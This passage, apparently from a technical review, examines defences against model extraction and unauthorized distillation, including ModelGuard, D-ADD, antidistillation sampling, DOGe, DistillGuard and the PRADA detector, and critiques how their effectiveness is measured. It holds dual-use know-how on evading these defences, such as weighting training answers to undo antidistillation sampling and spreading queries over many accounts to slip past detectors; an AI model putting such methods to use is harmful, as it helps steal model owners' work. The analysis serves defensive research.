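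MAD without the constraint falsifies some labels, so discarding the probabilities does not defeat it completely. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained only on the labels was still nine points less accurate than it was without the defence. Training on labels alone was the most effective evasion that Orekondy and colleagues tried. They also tried other architectures, other training algorithms and repeated queries. Repeating a query does not help because the defence gives the same altered answer each time.

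### Attackers who estimate the original answers

A more capable attacker tries to recover the victim's original answer from the altered one. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe a method they call the Bayes attack, which assumes the attacker knows the defence well enough to run it. The attacker runs the defence on many possible original answers and records each one with its altered version in a table. On receiving an altered answer, the attacker looks up every original answer that would have produced it and trains the surrogate on their average. If the table reflects how often each original answer occurs, this average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate based on the altered answers.

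The protection an alteration gives depends on how many different originals lead to the same altered answer, so even a large alteration may give none. Suppose a defence always swaps the probabilities of the second and third most likely classes, and an attacker can still identify those classes from some fixed pattern. The L1 distance may be large, but each altered answer has only one possible original, which the attacker recovers by swapping the probabilities back. Rounding changes the numbers much less, but the attacker can never recover the lost digits.

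Tang and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the attacker's error. If Y stands for the true answers to N queries with C classes, Ŷ for the altered answers and Ỹ for the attacker's estimate, then

E‖Ỹ − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp( 2h(Y|Ŷ) / NC ),

where h(Y|Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain Y remains to someone who has seen Ŷ. The stronger of their two defences, ModelGuard-S, chooses alterations that make this uncertainty large. They report that it gives a better balance of protection and utility against adaptive attackers than earlier defences do.

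A full table of possible answers would be enormous, so the experiments searched only the neighbourhood of each true answer. A real attacker does not know where that neighbourhood is, so the test favours the attacker, which is appropriate when testing whether a defence holds.

ModelGuard's bound applies to the error in the probabilities an attacker recovers, not to the surrogate trained on them. Because ModelGuard preserves the top label, an attacker whose recovered probabilities have a large squared error still has the victim's correct top label for every query. The bound therefore offers very little protection on a dataset like CIFAR-10, where Knockoff Nets worked nearly as well with labels as with probabilities.

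### False answers for suspicious queries

Attackers need the label most, so a strong defence has to falsify labels, and it can falsify many only if few of the false ones reach customers. Adaptive misinformation tries to achieve this by treating familiar and unfamiliar images differently. If the victim model's highest class probability exceeds a threshold, the service treats the image as familiar and returns an answer close to the true one. Otherwise, the answer comes mostly from a second model trained to avoid the correct class. These false answers are unrelated to the true ones, so an attacker can recover little of the true answers from them.

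The accuracy loss reported for the defence is measured on test images that resemble the training data. It therefore leaves out customers who submit blurred or unusual photographs, which the defence mistakes for extraction queries.

*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that compares the last 16 or 32 images from each account, as a group, with the victim's training data, class by class. The comparison uses the victim's internal features, which are the numbers a network calculates from an image before it assigns a class. If the difference is too great, the service returns a random answer.

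Against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, D-ADD cut the surrogate's accuracy from 87.11% to 12.42%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Adaptive misinformation left it at 77.2%. D-ADD did as well against a label-only attack, where the surrogate's accuracy fell from 89.01% to 10.24%. Mei and colleagues write that the victim's accuracy dropped by less than 0.1% at worst, but their results table shows drops of 0.28 points on MNIST and 0.37 on CIFAR-100, which are still small.

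They also tested an attacker who has some images of the right kind and mixes them with unrelated ones to make each window look more normal. They count D-ADD as robust if the attacker would have done better by training on the right images alone, and it passed every time. But an attacker who realises this can send only the right images, which D-ADD is designed to answer correctly. The table takes the larger of the two tests on each dataset, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

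| Dataset | Images of the right kind | Mixed queries, no defence | Mixed queries, D-ADD | Right images only | Fall if the attacker keeps mixing | Fall if the attacker stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 600 | 98.72% | 10.81% | 91.94% | 88 points | 7 points |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 81.00% | 13.66% | 73.88% | 67 points | 7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.44% | 27.46% | 70.48% | 62 points | 19 points |
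| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.72% | 14.03% | 33.16% | 48 points | 29 points |
| Flowers-17 | 500 | 85.88% | 12.35% | 51.76% | 74 points | 34 points |

The defence still does real damage to the surrogate on the harder tasks, because it stops the attacker from using easily obtained, unrelated images. But the last column is the fairer measure, since an attacker who knows about D-ADD would stop paying for random answers.

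Such an attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts. D-ADD fills each new account's window with training images so that customers get correct answers from the start, but an attacker's first few queries from each account get them too. Mei and colleagues estimate that exploiting this would take thousands of accounts.

### Defence success rate

Some papers summarise such results as a defence success rate, the share of attacks that the defence keeps below a chosen threshold. The next table applies several thresholds to the Knockoff results that Mei and colleagues report for their five victim models. The ensemble defence in the third row answers queries using several models trained to disagree about unfamiliar images.

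| Defence | Below 50% accuracy | Below 70% | Below 80% | Below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Ensemble | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D-ADD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adaptive misinformation scores no better than no defence at a threshold of 50%, but at 90% it gets a perfect score, the same as D-ADD. However, the MNIST surrogate is 83.5% accurate under adaptive misinformation and 10.18% accurate under D-ADD.

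The success rate depends just as much on which attacks are included. Orekondy and colleagues ran four attacks on each of six victims with no defence in place. Of the 24 resulting surrogates, 13 were below 50% accuracy and 20 were below 80%, so the success rate without a defence was 54% at the first threshold and 83% at the second. Adding more weak attacks would raise both figures. A defence's success rate is meaningless without the same rate for the undefended service, and even then the individual accuracies are more informative.

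### Surrogates that were weak to begin with

The quality of an undefended surrogate depends heavily on how well the researchers trained it. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained surrogates under 180 combinations of architecture, data, query budget and query strategy, against three CIFAR-10 victims that returned only labels. In one comparison, the victim had 93.61% accuracy and the attacker had labels for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A small network trained from scratch reached 50.41%, while a larger one that started from publicly available weights reached 82.31%.

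This 32-point gap is larger than the damage Prediction Poisoning did to Knockoff Nets on MNIST or CUB200. Suppose a researcher tests a defence on the small network and finds a surrogate with 48% accuracy. The defence looks very effective if that figure is compared with the victim's 93.61%, but it has lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about two points. Training a matched surrogate without the defence would reveal this. The researcher would still have to test the defence separately against the better network.

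Published attacks can also be too weak to test a defence well. One earlier attack listed by Oliynyk and colleagues reached 58.95% accuracy with 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, while their own reached 90.22% with 5,000. They also reached 78.51% with 10,000 queries that used pictures from an image generator. In the ES Attack experiments, truncation appeared to hold a CIFAR-10 surrogate to 69.64%. The victim models were different but had similar accuracy, and the comparison suggests that much of that protection came from the weakness of the attack.

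Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences that change labels, each set to alter about 1% of the victim's answers. In most cases the surrogate lost no more than one point. They conclude that no current preventive defence can protect an image classifier against label-only attacks, but two defences tested at one mild setting are too little evidence for that conclusion. D-ADD, by comparison, falsifies a far larger share of the labels it returns to a suspicious account.

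But their attackers queried with images much like those a customer would send. The larger network reached 89.43% accuracy with 45,000 images from CINIC-10, a different collection for the same task. When Mei and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, they treated images from another collection for that task as honest traffic. The more reliably D-ADD accepts customers' images from other collections, the more likely it is to accept this attacker's images too.

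## Altered answers from language models: a 2026 benchmark across attacks

A language-model service normally returns text without probabilities, so an owner who wants to spoil an attacker's training data has to change the words. Most anti-distillation methods focus on the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Surrogates learn a lot from worked solutions, but many customers only need the answer, so it seems possible to make the trace less useful for training without making the answer worse.

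The inventors of these methods have mostly tested them against an attacker who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested three of the methods (antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting) against three different attacks.

### How the three defences change the text

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, alter the choice of each token (a word or part of a word) while the victim is writing. Like MAD for image classifiers, their method, ADS, relies on a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate, here a small language model called the proxy. It works as follows:

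1. Calculate once, in advance, the gradient g of the proxy's loss on a task worth protecting, such as maths problems. Moving the proxy's parameters θ along g makes it worse at the task.
2. Make a second copy of the proxy and move it a small distance ε along g.
3. For every possible next token, compare the two copies: Δ = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε.
4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to exp(log p_victim / τ + λΔ), where τ is the usual sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

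A token with a high Δ is more likely under the worsened copy, so training on it should make a surrogate worse in the same way. Suppose the victim gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their Δ values are −5 and +5. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the victim now usually outputs the token that was originally less likely.

Using two copies saves computation. The owner wants to know how much one training step on a token would raise the proxy's loss. For a small step, this is proportional to the inner product of ∇ℓ (the gradient g) and ∇log p(token). Calculating the inner product directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But it is also the rate at which log p(token) changes as the parameters move along g, so running the two copies once gives an estimate for all tokens.

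Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrain the victim instead. They change only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. In effect the training minimises

L_task − λ · (1/N) Σ KL(P_victim ‖ P_proxy,i).

The first term keeps the victim's answers correct. The second pushes the victim's token probabilities away from those of N proxy models, but only in the reasoning, not in the final answer. After the owner completes this training, the service runs at its normal speed.

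In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the unmodified victim model generates its normal trace. A second model, instructed to make the trace less useful for training, rewrites it, and the service returns the rewritten version. The paper also describes a variant that optimises the rewriting with gradients, but the benchmark uses the instruction-based version.

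### The set-up of the benchmark

Liu and colleagues cover six attacks and ten defences. Three of the defences try to spoil training, and the other seven either detect queries or help to identify a copy.

They compared the attacks using two Meta models, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the victim and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the surrogate. For the defences, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. "Instruct" means that the developer has trained the model to follow instructions, and the Qwen surrogate has not had this training.

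The usual budget was 1,000 queries. For each pairing of attack and defence, Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate on the protected answers and a matched one on the clean answers, then subtracted the clean score from the defended one. A negative number means that the defence hurt the surrogate. They used two main scores:

- Accuracy is the unweighted mean over six public tests: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K. The first five are multiple-choice, and the surrogate writes nothing. Its answer is the option it considers most probable. Only GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, needs a written solution.
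- Fidelity is the BERTScore F1 between the surrogate's and the victim's answers, averaged over 3,000 open-ended prompts.

*BERTScore* (2019) compares two texts through embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents each token in its context. For a victim's answer y and a surrogate's answer ŷ,

P = (1/|ŷ|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(yᵢ, ŷⱼ), R = (1/|y|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(yᵢ, ŷⱼ), F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

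P is the average similarity between each of the surrogate's tokens and the most similar token in the victim's answer, and R is the same average with the two answers swapped. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so the benchmark rescales them as (F1 − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5. A rescaled score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score around 0 means the two answers are about as similar as two random sentences.

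### Accurate surrogates that do not sound like the victim

| Attack | Queries | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Fixed pool | Pairs in which the victim's answer is preferred to the surrogate's own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | Fixed pool | The victim's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Pool questions put into templates | Answer text parsed out of the victim's response | 61.05% | 0.073 |
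| QEDKS | Templates and follow-up questions | The victim's answers | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Fixed pool | The victim's answers compared with the surrogate's attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Fixed pool | Feedback from a model that learns to tell victim and surrogate apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

Model Leeching has the lowest fidelity, although its accuracy is within a tenth of a point of the highest. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but is two points less accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since Model Leeching keeps only the answer from the victim's response. A surrogate trained that way may reply "42" where the victim writes three paragraphs ending in 42, which greatly lowers its BERTScore.

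The benchmark's tests with rewritten answers suggest that BERTScore depends a lot on style. When the attacker paraphrased answers that carried a watermark called GINSEW, the surrogate's fidelity, measured by BERTScore F1, fell from 0.376 to 0.167, but its accuracy hardly changed, going from 56.31% to 56.17%.

BERTScore can also rate two answers as close matches when they differ in an important way, such as "The total is 41" and "The total is 42", which share all but one token. It therefore gives very little information about whether the surrogate repeats the victim's errors. It would be more direct to take the multiple-choice questions that the victim gets wrong and count how often the surrogate picks the same wrong option, compared with a model that was not trained on the victim's answers.

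Average accuracy can hide large differences between tasks. GAD comes last overall but has the best result on GSM8K, a maths test, at 86.05%. Its average is low partly because it scores 35.10% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Model Leeching gets 63.35%. The overall ranking would mislead an owner worried about a rival's maths model.

### What the defences did

The next table gives the undefended surrogate's accuracy and F1, followed by the change in each under the three defences. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

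| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% / −0.019 | −0.83 / −0.025 | −1.07 / −0.023 | −0.34 / −0.005 |
| QEDKS | 63.34% / 0.142 | −3.51 / −0.216 | +0.43 / +0.038 | −0.78 / −0.052 |
| SODA | 57.68% / 0.043 | +0.58 / −0.002 | −0.20 / 0.000 | −0.59 / −0.006 |

The only large effect was that of ADS on QEDKS, where accuracy fell from 63.34% to 59.83% and F1 from 0.142 to −0.074. Most of the other changes are too small to be informative. Even the benchmark's watermarks raised the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points and moved its F1 by up to 0.034 in either direction. DOGe's apparent improvement of the same surrogate is about that size, so it is only weak evidence that DOGe helps attackers, and it doesn't show that DOGe stops them. The benchmark also contains two scores for an undefended SeqKD surrogate with the Llama models and 1,000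 queries, 61.10% and 58.29%, and the gap between them is larger than eight of the nine accuracy changes in the table.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the defences work differently from attack to attack because the attacks use the answers differently. SODA, for example, turns the answers into preferences instead of imitating them. But the SeqKD surrogate may simply have barely trained. SeqKD goes through its 1,000 examples once in batches of 32, updating the surrogate about 31 times. QEDKS goes through them twice in batches of 16, making 125 updates at ten times the learning rate. SODA starts from the SeqKD surrogate and adds one more pass at a quarter of SeqKD's learning rate.

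Altered answers can harm a surrogate only through training, so they can do little harm to one that trains very little. The undefended SeqKD surrogate also had an F1 of −0.019, so its answers were no closer to the victim's than random sentences are to each other, and there was no fidelity for ADS to reduce.

The benchmark does not measure how much the three defences reduce the usefulness of the victim's answers, so the loss behind the one clear success is unknown. This gap is especially serious for ADS, because the same value of λ can do slight or severe damage depending on the models. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used ADS with λ = 0.052, and the victim kept about 82% accuracy on GSM8K. With a smaller proxy from the same family, the same setting cut the victim's accuracy to 21.42%, and λ had to be reduced to 0.027 to restore it. The benchmark used λ = 0.1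 with different models again. Without the accuracy of the protected answers, readers cannot tell whether ADS subtly poisoned the QEDKS training data or just made the text unusable.

### What the surrogate could do before the attack

A surrogate for a language model starts out as a capable model, and the benchmark's results at different query budgets suggest that it had most of its measured ability before the extraction attack. Each cell gives accuracy and F1.

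| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 0.343 | 61.10% / 0.337 | 60.54% / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 | 61.12% / 0.338 | 61.44% / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 | 61.05% / 0.073 | 56.30% / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 | 59.10% / 0.349 | 57.69% / 0.350 |

With SeqKD, 100 queries amount to three or four training updates, yet the surrogate scored 60.70% after 100 queries and 60.54% after 10,000. It is unlikely that the attack taught the surrogate nearly everything in so few small updates and then nothing more. The four attacks also have almost the same fidelity at 100 queries, between 0.337 and 0.350, even though one trains on bare answers and the others on full ones. At that point, all four surrogates were probably still close to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose output is already much like that of the larger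 model in the same family.

If so, QEDKS may have ranked first in fidelity because it preserved a resemblance that existed before the attack, and Model Leeching last because training on bare answers destroyed it. SeqKD and SODA, by contrast, lose fidelity at 10,000 queries because their surrogates begin to repeat themselves. In SeqKD's answers, the share of repeated four-word sequences rises from 12% to 46%. This repetition barely affects average accuracy, since five of the six tests in that average require no writing.

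The starting models' scores on the same tests would clear up most of this, but Liu and colleagues do not give them. The closest figures come from their lineage test, where the untouched Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the victim on 27.8% of multiple-choice questions. The SeqKD surrogate agreed on 25.2%, so on that measure there was no copying for a defence to prevent. The QEDKS surrogate, however, agreed on 46.7%.

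With a starting score, a reader can calculate how much of what the attacker gained the defence took away:

share of extraction gain removed = (clean − defended) / (clean − starting model).

A share of 0% means that the defence had no effect, and 100% means that the attack did not improve the surrogate. Above 100%, the protected answers made the surrogate worse than it was before the attack. A negative share means that the defence helped the attacker.

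ADS lowered the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy by 3.51 points, but how much protection that represents depends on the starting model's accuracy. If the starting model scored 45%, ADS would have removed 19% of the surrogate's gain from training. At 57% it would have removed 55%, and at 62% more than twice the gain. A starting accuracy of 57% is a reasonable guess, because the SeqKD and SODA surrogates trained so little and scored just under 58%. If that guess is right, ADS was considerably more effective against QEDKS than a fall of 3.51 points sounds.

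The share is undefined when the clean surrogate scores the same as the starting model, because the denominator is zero. It is useless when the gain is small compared with the noise. With a starting score of 57%, for example, SeqKD would have gained 0.62 points and ADS would have removed 0.83, giving a meaningless share of 134%. If the clean surrogate scores below the starting model, as Model Leeching's probably does at 10,000 queries, the attack itself has lowered the score and there is no gain for the defence to remove. The three raw scores are therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

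### DistillGuard and the value of the working

Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, ran a simpler comparison that does measure the utility cost. The victim was Qwen3-14B, the surrogate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the attacker sent 10,000 queries and trained on the answers unfiltered. Jiang tested nine settings: paraphrasing at three strengths, deliberately wrong answers to 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts, cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and removing the reasoning. Two ratios summarise the results:

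DE = defended surrogate's score / undefended surrogate's score,

DC = 1 − (defended victim's score / undefended victim's score).

An owner wants both to be low. On three tests, of maths, coding and conversation, 26 of the 27 DE values lay between 0.930 and 1.026. Paraphrasing at full strength raised the surrogate's maths score from 67.8% to 69.4%, which is within the sampling error of about two points for a 500-question test. Giving wrong answers to 30% of prompts lowered the victim's maths accuracy for customers by nearly a quarter and the surrogate's by 1.2 points.

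Removing the reasoning was the exception, cutting the surrogate's maths score to 31.4%. Its coding score rose slightly, from 150 to 154 problems out of 164. Jiang concludes that reasoning traces are necessary for transferring mathematical ability. However, the same defence also reduced the victim's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. The victim had already solved the problems before the defence removed the working, so its final answers should have been as good as before. The fall suggests that the defence often removed or damaged the answers too. If so, the surrogate was learning partly from broken answers, and the result is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning than it appears.

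DE also doesn't account for the starting model's accuracy. Jiang reports that the surrogate with a DE of 0.463 ended up well below its accuracy before any training. The defence therefore removed more than 100% of the attack's gain, although the value could be read as meaning that almost half survived. A DE close to 1 can also understate the defence's effect. When 15% of the answers were wrong, the surrogate scored 65.6% on maths, a DE of 0.968. If the starting model had scored 62% (an invented figure), the defence would have removed 38% of the gain.

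The published results for trace rewriting look much stronger than its results in the benchmark. According to Allouah and colleagues, its inventors reported that it cut a surrogate's GSM8K accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% while the victim's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten training traces that the inventors had released and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. On that dataset the defence mostly deleted the working, so a customer who wanted to follow the solution would have received almost nothing. The deletions did not lower the victim's accuracy, because the answers were still right. The benchmark's queries are mostly ordinary chat requests, many of which have no working to delete, which may be one reason trace rewriting did so little there.

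ADS has a milder form of the same problem. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) calls it "anti-distillation hacking": the model reaches the correct answer, but its reasoning has become hard to read. Some of the ADS traces that Allouah and colleagues print repeat the word "raid" many times in a row. An owner who sells worked solutions, or whose customers check them, needs a separate measure of whether a person can still follow the trace. Allouah and colleagues used a language model to grade this from 1 to 5, and checked its grades against a person's on 30 traces.

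### Attackers who choose what to learn from

A surrogate does not have to treat all the answers equally. A trace full of "raid" is easy to ignore, and Allouah and colleagues built an attacker who does this systematically. For each batch of answers, the attacker

1. calculates which change to the surrogate would most reduce its loss on a set of held-out problems;
2. gives each answer a value v, according to how far training on it would move the surrogate in that direction;
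3. weights the answers in proportion to exp(ηv), where η sets how choosy the attacker is;
4. trains on the weighted batch.

The value v is essentially the quantity that ADS uses to select harmful tokens, with the sign reversed. The attacker needs held-out problems with solutions, but sends no further queries and rewrites nothing.

They also propose a defence of their own, product of experts (PoE), which mixes the victim's token probabilities with those of a proxy:

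p ∝ p_victim^(1−γ) · p_proxy^γ.

This moves the victim's answers towards what a small model would write, whereas DOGe moves them away. Both could work in principle, because a surrogate learns little from text it could have written itself or from text that makes no sense. Measuring distance from a proxy model, in either direction, therefore cannot replace training a surrogate and measuring it.

The table shows how the two defences performed on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The shares are calculated from the published accuracies, using starting scores of 0.76% and 1.01%.

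| Test | Defence | Surrogate, plain training | Gain removed | Surrogate, weighted training | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 57.2% | – | 56.7% | – |
| GSM8K | ADS | 34.3% | 41% | 51.5% | 9% |
| GSM8K | PoE | 39.3% | 32% | 49.5% | 13% |
| MATH | None | 15.2% | – | 15.3% | – |
| MATH | ADS | 9.0% | 44% | 13.5% | 13% |
| MATH | PoE | 9.0% | 44% | 12.9% | 17% |

Weighting the answers undoes most of the effect of ADS. It also reverses the ranking of the two defences on GSM8K, although the two-point gap under weighted training is not much larger than the variation between runs. PoE also slows the victim model less, taking 1.6 times as long as the undefended model to generate an answer, compared with 2.9 times for ADS.

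The starting score of 0.76% on school maths probably reflects a failure to set out answers in the expected form as well as a lack of skill, since a model that reaches 57% after a short round of training could presumably do some arithmetic before it. If so, part of the gain comes from learning the format, which a model can do even from damaged traces, and the shares understate how much mathematical skill the defences removed.

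Without access to the victim, the same surrogate trained only on questions and final answers scored 3.43% on GSM8K and 11.25% on MATH. Under either defence, an attacker using plain training would have scored higher on MATH by ignoring the victim's traces, while one using weighted training still gained about two points from querying the victim.

### Testing attack and defence together

Allouah and colleagues describe their attacker as deliberately weak, so the protection left in the last column is an upper limit. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests a defence that disturbs the style of the traces. It found that an older paraphrasing model failed to repair them and that surrogates trained on the paraphrased text still did badly. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real attackers probably then train the surrogate by trial and error on problems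 with checkable answers, and that defences measured before this step look stronger than they are.

Because the result depends so heavily on the attacker, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that every claim about a defence should state how many queries the attacker may send, how many distinct prompts the attacker has, and what the service lets customers send and see. The first two numbers differ when the attacker repeats questions. A thousand queries can be a hundred questions asked ten times each, and a language model that picks its tokens at random may give the attacker ten different answers to choose from for each question. The benchmark states a query budget, but neither it nor DistillGuard tests repeated questions.

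Kurmanji, Au and colleagues go further in a position paper of June 2026, *Benchmarking Unauthorized Distillation Should Be Attack-Defense Co-Evaluation under API Constraints*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the paper proposes separate tests for collecting data, training on a fixed dataset, detecting the attack and intervening against it, but does not build the benchmark. Separating collection from training would help explain the result on ADS, because SeqKD and QEDKS differ in both. A first answer would need only eight surrogates, covering every combination of the two attacks' queries and training settings, with and without the defence. If ADS hurts every surrogate trained at QEDKS's higher learning rate, whichever queries it learned from, then the difference between the attacks came mostly from their training settings.

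## PRADA: a detector reported with full detection and no false alarms

A query detector leaves a service's answers unchanged until it suspects a client, so honest customers are unaffected if it raises no false alarms. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) wrote in the abstract of *PRADA* that their detector catches all known extraction attacks, with a 100% success rate and no false positives. The evaluation they published in 2019 is more mixed, and other researchers have since tested the detector on attacks and traffic that the original evaluation did not cover.

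### Looking for regular gaps

PRADA looks at the distances between the images a client has sent, rather than judging each image on its own. Distances between points picked at random in a bounded space, such as a cube, roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's images to follow a similar pattern. An attacker who makes synthetic images by moving earlier ones a fixed step produces the same distance repeatedly, which puts a spike in the curve.

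For each new image from a client, PRADA

1. notes the class that the victim model predicts, and compares the image with the stored images from the same client and class;
2. records the distance to the nearest of them, using ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values;
3. stores the new image too, unless it is unusually close to one already stored;
4. once the client has more than 100 recorded distances, discards any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean, and calculates how normal the rest look;
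5. flags the client if the result is below a threshold, δ.

The measure of normality is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean and the aᵢ are constants derived from the expected values of a sorted normal sample. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.

Ten distances are too few for PRADA, but they are enough to show the calculation. The figures are invented.

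| Client | Distances, sorted | W |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 0.996 |
| Attacker | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 0.66 |

For ten values, the constants are 0.5739, 0.3291, 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399. The first multiplies the gap between the largest and smallest values, the second multiplies the gap between the second largest and second smallest, and so on. The honest client's gaps are 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0, so the numerator is 8.81², or 77.7, and the denominator is 78. The attacker sent a few real images, which gave the distances 6, 7 and 9, then seven synthetic ones, each two units from an earlier image. With δ at 0.95, PRADA would flag the attacker and pass the honest client.

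W depends only on the shape of the distribution, so multiplying all the distances by ten or adding five to each leaves it unchanged. PRADA also does not check what the images show, so someone who sent photographs of shoes to a digit classifier would score 0.996 if the distances matched the honest client's.

### The original results

Juuti and colleagues defended two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for German traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran up to four attacks on each:

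- Tramer sends 5,000 images of random noise, then searches for points close to the boundaries between classes;
- Papernot starts with ten real images per class and moves each a fixed step towards another class, doubling the collection every round;
- T-RND also starts with ten real images per class, but takes larger steps towards randomly chosen classes;
- COLOR starts in the same way and shifts the images' colours at random.

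T-RND and COLOR are the team's own inventions. The table gives the number of queries each attack had sent when PRADA flagged it.

| Victim and threshold | FPR | Tramer | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Signs, δ = 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
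| Signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one kind of honest client | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA caught every attack on digits without a false alarm. On traffic signs, none of the thresholds caught every attack while avoiding false alarms. The threshold with no false alarms missed the T-RND attack, because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances similar to those between real traffic signs.

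T-RND was also the most effective of the four attacks for producing adversarial examples. Juuti and colleagues used its finished surrogate to design images meant to receive a chosen wrong label, and the traffic-sign victim model gave 84.8% of them that label, compared with 41.1% for Papernot.

### Who stood in for the honest users

Researchers seldom have traffic from a real service, so they simulate its customers with public datasets. Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 honest clients, each sending 6,000 images drawn at random from one source. For the digit classifier, the sources were MNIST itself, digits from the US Postal Service (USPS) and images of random pixels. For the sign classifier, they were GTSRB, Belgian traffic signs and images of random pixels.

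Using several sources was better practice than using only the victim's own test set. But the team found the thresholds of 0.96 and 0.87 by raising δ until these same clients began to set off alarms. The false-positive rate of zero was therefore guaranteed for these clients, and a fair estimate would require new ones.

The number of clients was also small, with only 15 querying the digit classifier. If 18% of all such clients set off alarms, about one in twenty samples of 15 would still contain no client that did.

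The FPR and the detection rate are also measured over different units. An attack counts as detected if PRADA flags it at any point. For honest clients, the team split each client's traffic into chunks of 50 queries, and the FPR is the share of chunks with an alarm. At δ = 0.90, an FPR of 0.6% means roughly 14 chunks out of 2,400. These chunks could all have come from one of the 20 simulated clients or from 14 different ones, so the share of honest clients wrongly flagged could be anywhere from 5% to 70%.

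Drawing images at random also removes any connection between one query and the next. Juuti and colleagues recognised this and simulated a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, using 207 series of 30 pictures each. Pictures within a series lie close together and pictures from different series lie far apart, so the distances do not form a bell curve. At δ = 0.94, the only setting that detected T-RND, these queries caused many false alarms. The 0.1% in the table excludes these queries.

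This is a difficulty for PRADA because the paper describes the detector as particularly suited to models that run on a customer's own device, and gives autonomous driving as an example. A device has a single client, so an attacker cannot spread queries over many accounts. But a car's legitimate queries come in series.

### How much the attacker has by then

A detection rate counts an attack flagged after 100 queries the same as one flagged after 100,000. Queries-to-detection measures this difference by counting the queries a client has sent when the detector first flags it. The difference matters because the attacker keeps the answers received up to that point and can train a surrogate on them.

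The number of queries answered before detection means little without knowing how much fidelity a surrogate can reach with those answers. Juuti and colleagues measured fidelity with an F-score that treats the victim's labels as correct and weights every class equally. On digits, the Tramer attack made 5,560 queries before it was detected, but even 102,400 queries gave a surrogate with only 6.3% fidelity, so the late detection did the owner no harm.

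PRADA flagged T-RND after 130 queries, 0.13% of the full attack. But 100 of those queries were real digits, and a surrogate trained on them alone had 82.9% fidelity, compared with 97.9% after the full attack. Early detection limited the attack more on traffic signs, where COLOR's surrogate had 32.0% fidelity from the real images alone and 62.5% after the full attack.

PRADA could hardly have raised the alarm sooner. It needs more than 100 distances before it runs its test, and the first image that the victim puts in each class adds none because there is nothing to compare it with. An attack that starts with images from all ten classes, as T-RND does, therefore cannot set off an alarm before its 111th query. An attacker could avoid the test entirely by abandoning each account after 100 queries, though the full T-RND attack would then need 1,024 accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that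 enough accounts defeat the detector.

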